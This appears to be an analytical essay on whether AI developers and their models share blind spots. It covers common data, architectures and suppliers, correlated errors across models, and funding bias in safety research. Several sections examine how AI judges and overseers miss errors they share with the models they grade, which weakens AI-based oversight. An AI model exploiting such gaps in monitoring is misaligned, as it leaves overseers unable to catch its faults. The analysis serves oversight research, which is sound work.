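Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the average gap would be closer to eight months.

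Universities are much further behind in building models. Only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from academia alone, compared with 87 from companies. But small groups can still do useful work on methods. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. Stanford HAI attributes OLMo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

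An academic can examine an open-weight model that is nearly as capable as the best closed one. But the closed model's developer may have trained it differently, so she cannot assume that the two models have the same faults.

### Web data and network design

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all large models learn from publicly available data, which developers collect themselves or take from existing datasets. One widely used source is Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation found in 2024 that at least 64% of 47 language models published since 2019 had used it. Models from different companies may therefore have learned some of the same false claims from the same pages.

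Nobody outside the companies can measure how much the training data of today's frontier models overlaps. In 2020 OpenAI reported that Common Crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix, but it no longer publishes such figures. Developers filter web pages in their own ways, buy material from publishers and use data from their own customers, which should make their data less alike by an unknown amount.

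Most frontier language models are also versions of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer processes each word partly by comparing it with the other words in the input. If the design handles some kind of problem badly, models from every company that uses it may share that weakness.

Developers have modified the transformer, and outsiders can sometimes detect the differences. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Epoch AI timed how long models took to begin answering as inputs got longer. The delay grew roughly with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The timings cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the systems that run them.

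### Post-training and its suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have all described training models on human or automated judgements of their answers. They share this broad method, but the judgements and the rules for making them are mostly secret.

Some developers buy this material from the same suppliers. Wan and colleagues name Scale AI, Turing and Mercor as suppliers. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, Reuters reported that Google had been Scale's largest customer and planned to leave. If a supplier told its workers to prefer confident answers and sold the resulting ratings to two developers, both models could become overconfident, and neither developer would see the other's instructions.

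### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation can carry errors more directly, because the student model learns to imitate the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about rivals who train on their models' outputs, according to Quartz.

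These are accusations by competitors, and other evidence is weaker. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, for example, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. Even then, developers would be sharing a source, since every developer that crawls the web now collects text written by other companies' models.

Developers could settle some of these questions by naming the models their own are derived from. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes whether they disclose this.

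### Common benchmarks

Developers use many of the same benchmarks to compare methods and advertise results, so a mistake in one benchmark can influence several companies at once. MMLU was for years a standard test of general knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. A developer that chose its methods by MMLU scores would have rewarded some wrong answers.

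Leaked test questions are harder to detect. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If several companies' training data contain the same leaked questions, all their scores will be too high, and comparing those scores will not reveal the error.

### Staff and coding tools

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies have competed for researchers ever since. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also recruited top researchers with offers of very high pay. People who change jobs can spread good safety practices and warnings about past failures, but they can also carry an unexamined assumption from one company to another.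 There is no public data on how often either happens.

AI now writes much of the code at these companies. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) had recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company considers necessary to keep up with rivals.

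OpenAI and Anthropic each make their own coding agents, so a fault in one agent may spread mainly within the company that made it. That company can still lose a check on its errors if the same agent writes both the training software and the tests for it, because the same misinterpretation of the task may affect both. Published data do not show how much of one developer's code comes from a rival's model.

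### Less disclosure than before

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 kinds of information about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall may have occurred because the researchers changed the list and raised the standard for several items. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

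Companies were most secretive about training inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. IBM earned all 34, so disclosure is possible, although IBM has less to lose because it does not compete at the frontier. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and the commercial value of computing infrastructure encourage secrecy.

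Stanford HAI similarly found that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without their training code and only four had fully open code, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open code as unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

The number of AI papers is still growing, but the leading companies reveal less about their main products. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's data and design in detail, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld both, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. After such a delay, outsiders would be studying methods that the company might already have replaced.

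### Models that outsiders cannot use

Some models never reach the public, including one of those Anthropic tested in Irregular's environment. Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased. Others are released late, such as OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. In the meantime, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access.

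Comparisons of open and closed models usually leave out this waiting period. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months and open-weight developers then need another four to match it, outsiders will be eight months behind what the company's own staff can study. Early access shortens the wait only for testers the company chooses.

Even a released model may be open to only limited inspection. In 2025 the most common form of release was access through the developer's own servers, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Users can question such a model and read its answers but cannot examine its weights.

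### Real differences between developers

Companies that rely on similar methods can still train their models differently. Anthropic has trained Claude to criticise and revise its answers according to a written list of principles. OpenAI has trained some models to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. Both methods depend on written rules and on a model's ability to apply them. Because the rules and the training differ, a request that gets past one company's safeguards may not get past the other's.

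Some newer companies have moved further away from the usual approach. Safe Superintelligence began with a plan to build safe superintelligent AI without selling other products first, which would free it from the pressure of frequent releases. But its founders came from the established industry and may share many of its technical assumptions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts one of the most basic of those assumptions, that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations will develop.

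## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Developers disclose little about how they build their models, but anyone with access can give several models the same questions and compare their mistakes. These comparisons usually find that models from different companies get the same questions wrong more often than would happen by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to a lack of independence and how much is due to some questions being hard for all models.

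### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

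When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with each feature of a pair, holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often, while models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. By these estimates, two of the best models from rival companies share more mistakes than two average models from one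 company.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy. The Helm questions come from MMLU, in which Gema and colleagues found some faulty questions. Suppose that the key marks two strong models wrong on the same 15 questions in every 100, but that on five of these the key is wrong and both models gave the true answer. Even if they chose at random on the other ten, they would agree on

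(5 + 10/3) / 15 = 56%

of their supposed mistakes. Weak models miss many more questions than the key does, so a faulty key explains less of the agreement among them.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Counting weak and strong models equally would lose some accuracy anyway, but here the weaker models also tended to choose the same wrong option.

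### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the three companies' models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of checkers, the three are worth

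3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though those figures come from earlier research and not from the same questions.

A high correlation is weaker evidence of shared faults here than it seems. Suppose two people who have never met both correctly give a 30% chance to each of many unrelated events. Both have an error of −0.7 whenever an event happens and 0.3 whenever it does not, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither has made a mistake. The errors of unrelated climate models can look alike for the same reason. The figure of 1.2 is a correct measure of how little anyone gains by averaging the three forecasts. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

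Newer models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest general-purpose models made closely correlated forecasts in a 2025 tournament, but forecasts from xAI's Grok 4 and a model with extra training for forecasting were less correlated with the others. Pooling forecasts does not always help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people forecast how new ventures would fare, and a combination of all 20 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding only GPT-5 Mini to Gemini gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

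Researchers can use numerical estimates to separate a model's random errors from the errors it makes every time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. On any one question, a model's answers varied independently around its own average. But that average was often far from the truth, so asking the same model thirty times and combining the answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

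Switching between models helped only a little more, because different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explained about a sixth of the error that a model repeated on every attempt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but their accuracy barely improved. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken this agreement for evidence that they were correct.

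### AI models as judges of AI models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, to compare systems and to produce ratings for training. If the grading model makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, it will mark some of them as correct.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the answer key with a judge's own answers. Suppose a judge is right on 80 questions out of 100. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on all the other questions. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the judge's 20 errors, it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model, right on 90 questions including all of the judge's 80, loses credit for the ten that only it gets right. If it shares six of the judge's mistakes, it scores 86 instead of 90. Using the judge's answers as the key raises the weaker model's score, lowers the stronger model's and narrows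 the gap between them from 30 points to 14.

In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses its best model to test a better new one could therefore miss some of the improvement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with judges that read free-text answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not treat all accurate models as alike. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. An existing measure corrects for this:

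similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and identical models score 1. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

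Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Preventing models from judging themselves therefore does not remove the bias.

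Differences between models were also useful in training. In "weak-to-strong" training, a large model learns from a small model's answers, as a stand-in for supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the large models started at 75.1% accuracy. Their small supervisors started at 79.2% because they had been trained on the specific task. After learning from the supervisors, the large models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more, though this relationship was much weaker after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

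Part of the gain came from knowledge the large model lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small supervisor got right but a large model still got wrong after training on the true answers. Large models that learned from the supervisor got 42% of these right. A supervisor with exactly the same weaknesses as its student could not have supplied that knowledge.

A panel of judges reduces these problems less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel. By Kohli's measure, the nine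 models were equivalent to about two independent judges, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison may favour humans, because the answer counted as right was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

The most recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

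| Study | Task | Judges or answers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
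| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |

If all frontier judges were as alike as these three, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent judges. Adding weaker models raises the effective number of independent judges but doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

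Ignoring the overlap can also mislead a developer about which system is better. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote from ten open-weight judges as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared once they counted each prompt once.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models tend to give similar answers even when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models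 wrote the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity, because any two sensible metaphors about time share a topic and a format. They found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Pairs of answers in the original data still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

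Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the metaphors form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. In the original data, 90% of the answers compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. That is very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models with people on a simpler task. When free to pick any answer, two different models picked the same one 37% of the time, and two people did so 14% of the time.

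A narrow range of answers is a different problem from a shared mistake. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, though mathematicians know about 200. Euclid's proof is correct, so it would mislead nobody. But researchers who ask AI models for ideas may keep getting the same few, which is the danger Kitcher described in his example of chemists who all choose X-rays.

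### Does question difficulty explain the agreement?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that studies of AI models have not allowed enough for this. Kim and colleagues, who included Garg, acknowledged that the measure in their study ignores differences in difficulty.

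Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If this null model is right, then once we know the abilities and difficulties, one model's mistakes tell us nothing more about another's. Any correlation left over is a sign of monoculture.

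They applied the method to questions from the same two leaderboards. When they assumed every question was equally hard, the models' errors appeared strongly correlated. Most of the correlation disappeared when they allowed difficulty to vary, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The result depends on how difficulty is defined. Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own difficulty, so if most models choose the same wrong option, the method treats that option as hard to reject. A shared misconception about Colombian law would therefore show up as a hard question. That may be accurate if the option would also fool lawyers. But if it fools only AI models, people who rely on several models to check one another still have a problem, even though the method attributes the shared error to difficulty.

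Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain away any correlation. With three models, for example, each question falls into one of eight types, according to which of the models get it right. Once we know a question's type, we know every model's result, so learning one result gives no further information about the others and the models count as independent. This works even if the three models are exact copies, in which case they all get a question right or all get it wrong. Researchers therefore cannot determine from data alone whether models are independent. They must first decide which causes of agreement they consider harmless, and Jo and colleagues advise them to justify that choice and test several alternatives.

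Jo and colleagues' other main finding is that shared errors are hard to detect when all the models being compared are similar. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Forty were of one type, random forests, and shared many weaknesses. When Jo and colleagues analysed the random forests alone, their errors seemed uncorrelated, because any person they all misclassified seemed hard for any model to classify. The correlation reappeared after they added other types of model that classified some of those people correctly. Similarly, OpenAI's models on Helm seemed independent when analysed alone, but correlated with one another when analysed alongside other companies' models.

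For Helm as a whole, Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or all too similar for the method to reveal what they share. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models formed two groups that matched their families and makers better than their skill at particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found little pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. Much of the remaining pattern came from one very small model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

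Researchers can instead measure difficulty using test-takers other than the models under study. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators, which explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of open-weight judges, and the average correlation between frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. Difficulty thus explains little of the agreement when researchers estimate it from people or weaker models, though it explains most of it when they estimate it from the models under study.

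This suggests that some questions are hard specifically for current leading models, and a differently built system could help with those. The evidence is not conclusive, because the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time and so measure difficulty only roughly. Wrong labels could also produce the pattern, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label while weaker ones would be divided.

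### Errors of models and errors of their builders

These studies all measure models' mistakes, which can differ from the mistakes of the people who build them. Comparing the models' answers to exam questions would not have predicted that three developers would all miss the flaw at Irregular.

Models can also share an error because they were trained on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from gaps in the training data from errors that come from the randomness of training. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and several companies train on the same random sample of 1,000 cases. The chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains nobody, every company's model may fail on that group. Retraining on the same data would do little to fix this, although it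 can help with errors that come from randomness. The engineers need not have believed anything false about the group, and some may even have known that the data were thin.

The models may pick up some errors from the public whose writing they learn from. Spiro found that the models overestimated some topics more than others, in a pattern similar to that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (correlation 0.87). But the correlation is based on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

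A shared training method does not always make models' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues gave open-weight judge models from three families the same further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. A mistake shared by two companies' models is therefore only weak evidence that their researchers share an assumption.

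The link is stronger where researchers rely on models to check their work. If two companies compare training methods using model judges that miss the same kinds of error, both may adopt the same flawed method, even if their staff think very differently. Using a rival's model as the judge would offer limited protection if the two companies' models are as similar as GPT, Claude and Grok were in Hossain and colleagues' test.

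It is less clear how often people adopt a model's mistakes. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear sign that forecasters moved towards the models' predictions more than the eventual outcomes would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and experienced forecasters may be unusually reluctant to defer to AI.

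To test directly whether the people who build the models miss the same flaws, researchers could give engineers from several companies the same flawed safety evaluation, keep the groups from conferring, and record which flaws each group missed. They could base the design on Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers.

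## Do shared commercial incentives create shared blind spots?

Companies that share no data or methods can still make the same mistake if each profits from the same conclusion, such as that a model is ready for release or that a risk is small. A company that concludes otherwise faces delays, extra work or bad publicity.

Suppose that two developers each miss 10% of the faults they would gladly fix and 60% of the faults that would delay a release, and that both kinds of fault are equally common. Each developer misses 35% of faults overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given fault with probability 0.35², or 12%. The actual probability is

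(0.1² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.185.

If one developer has missed a fault, the chance that the other has missed it too rises from 35% to 53%. Inconvenient faults therefore have the same effect as the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, though they need not be technically difficult to find.

A company can favour a convenient conclusion without lying, by demanding stronger evidence for bad news than for good. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) gives an example from Meta. In a study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted benefits as statistically significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold. A later collaboration on the 2020 election found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using Meta's platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the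 researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, but even the corrected result would have counted as significant in the well-being study.

### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also bias a field without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that doctors once prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989, a large trial found that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. They are thought to have killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

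Researchers had disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. The researchers who used it published many papers, wrote textbooks and advised the regulator, and eventually even researchers without company money adopted it. Morganroth's views did not change when he took the companies' money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

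Holman and Bruner think three conditions are enough to produce this bias: researchers start with different methods, the field rewards productivity, and companies choose whom to fund.

The same thing could happen in AI. Imagine 12 honest research groups that estimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice. The true rate is 5%. Six groups use a quick automated test that finds 2%, and six use long expert interviews that find 8%. Each group publishes two studies a year, so the average published estimate is correct. Developers then fund the quick-test groups, so each of those groups can now publish six a year.

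| Who receives money | Share of studies using the quick test | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5.0% |
| Quick-test groups, from developers | 75% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus public grants for 24 more studies to the most productive groups | 83% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with the public grants spread equally over all 12 groups | 67% | 4.0% |

The bias grows as new researchers replace those who retire. If newcomers learn their methods from existing groups in proportion to how much those groups publish, developer funding alone would make the next generation nine quick-test groups and three interview groups. Under the same funding rule, 90% of studies would then use the quick test, and the average estimate would fall to 2.6%.

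Holman and Bruner built this process into a version of Zollman's model with 20 researchers. Each researcher's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is, and newcomers tend to copy productive researchers. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors its drug by more than a set amount. Even modest industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. Public grants to the most productive researchers made this worse, because industry money had helped those researchers qualify. Grants helped when the public funder ignored work that industry had paid for.

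Industry had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because there were no other methods to select from. A variety of methods usually protects against error, but it also gives a sponsor more methods to choose from.

### Selective sharing of real results

In December 1953 the heads of six competing American tobacco companies jointly hired a public relations firm because evidence that smoking causes cancer threatened them all. The research committee they set up promoted independent studies that happened to favour smoking and paid for new studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models both tactics by adding two kinds of people to Zollman's model. Policy makers learn from some of the scientists but do no experiments. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on only those that favour the worse treatment.

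All of these results are real. If one treatment works 50% of the time and another 55%, about 26% of ten-patient studies of the better treatment will have fewer than five successes. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settled on the better treatment while the policy makers became almost certain that the other one was better.

Larger studies are the best protection. Only about 13% of studies with 100 patients would point the wrong way, and fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more of the scientists. But if they listened to a fixed number, they often did worse as the field grew, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. Long scientific debates could also help the propagandist, so the slow communication that protects scientists in Zollman's model can harm the people who rely on those scientists.

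The second tactic is to run new studies and publish only the convenient ones. Under this tactic, the propagandist did best by splitting a fixed budget into the smallest possible studies. Extra independent scientists helped policy makers because the propagandist no longer used their results. An AI company could mislead officials in the same way if it ran hundreds of small safety tests and released only the reassuring results. However, the simulated policy makers never suspected this selection, while real officials may discount a company's evidence about its own product.

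### Sponsorship in medicine

Medicine has much better data on sponsorship than AI does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored trials relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
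| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

Sponsored trials favoured the product being tested 1.27 times as often as independent trials did, so if 60 of every 100 independent trials favoured it, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The evidence on harms is too weak to show a difference. Sponsored trials did not look careless by the usual standards, and they were more likely than independent trials to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

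These ratios do not prove that sponsorship changes results. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, or compare them with weak alternatives. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both, so she looked at psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

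Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference came from companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, and differences in dosage or patients did not explain it. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

Wyeth and Eli Lilly had opposite interests in those trials, so a doctor who read studies from both companies could have noticed the contradiction. But rivals sometimes share an interest. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) describes a study of authors who wrote about calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drugs. Even authors with ties to competing manufacturers were less critical of the drugs than authors with no ties to industry. The study could not establish whether the money or the opinions came first.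 Still, general doubt about new drugs may be unwelcome to the whole industry, even though two companies have opposite interests when their drugs are compared.

### Who pays for research on AI safety

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that public and non-profit institutions were the main funders of papers at top AI conferences, while industry funded about 9% in 2022, down from 11% in 2020. These counts understate companies' influence, though, because companies also supply computing power and employ researchers directly. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

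Safety research is a much smaller field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on other aspects, so a few large employers could noticeably change what the field studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 383 of them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

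Nobody has shown that industrial selection is happening in AI safety, but research on social media fits the pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years. Industry ties were unusually common in studies of why people share false news, and unusually rare in studies of how the platforms work. The data cannot show whether the support changed anyone's choice of topic.

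### What companies study and what they neglect

Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release. To see how much work dealt with risks in actual use, they searched the titles and abstracts of all generative AI papers from the same institutions for keywords. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Converting their counts to rates gives a more mixed picture than the two totals.

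| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because paying customers notice these faults quickly. They wrote much less about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. This pattern fits commercial incentives, but some of the counts are tiny, with only six company papers on persuasion and flattery.

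Universities also neglected several of these subjects, and no paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Profit therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders lack data on how people use AI products. They also blame a school of thought that spread from companies to universities and emphasises catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

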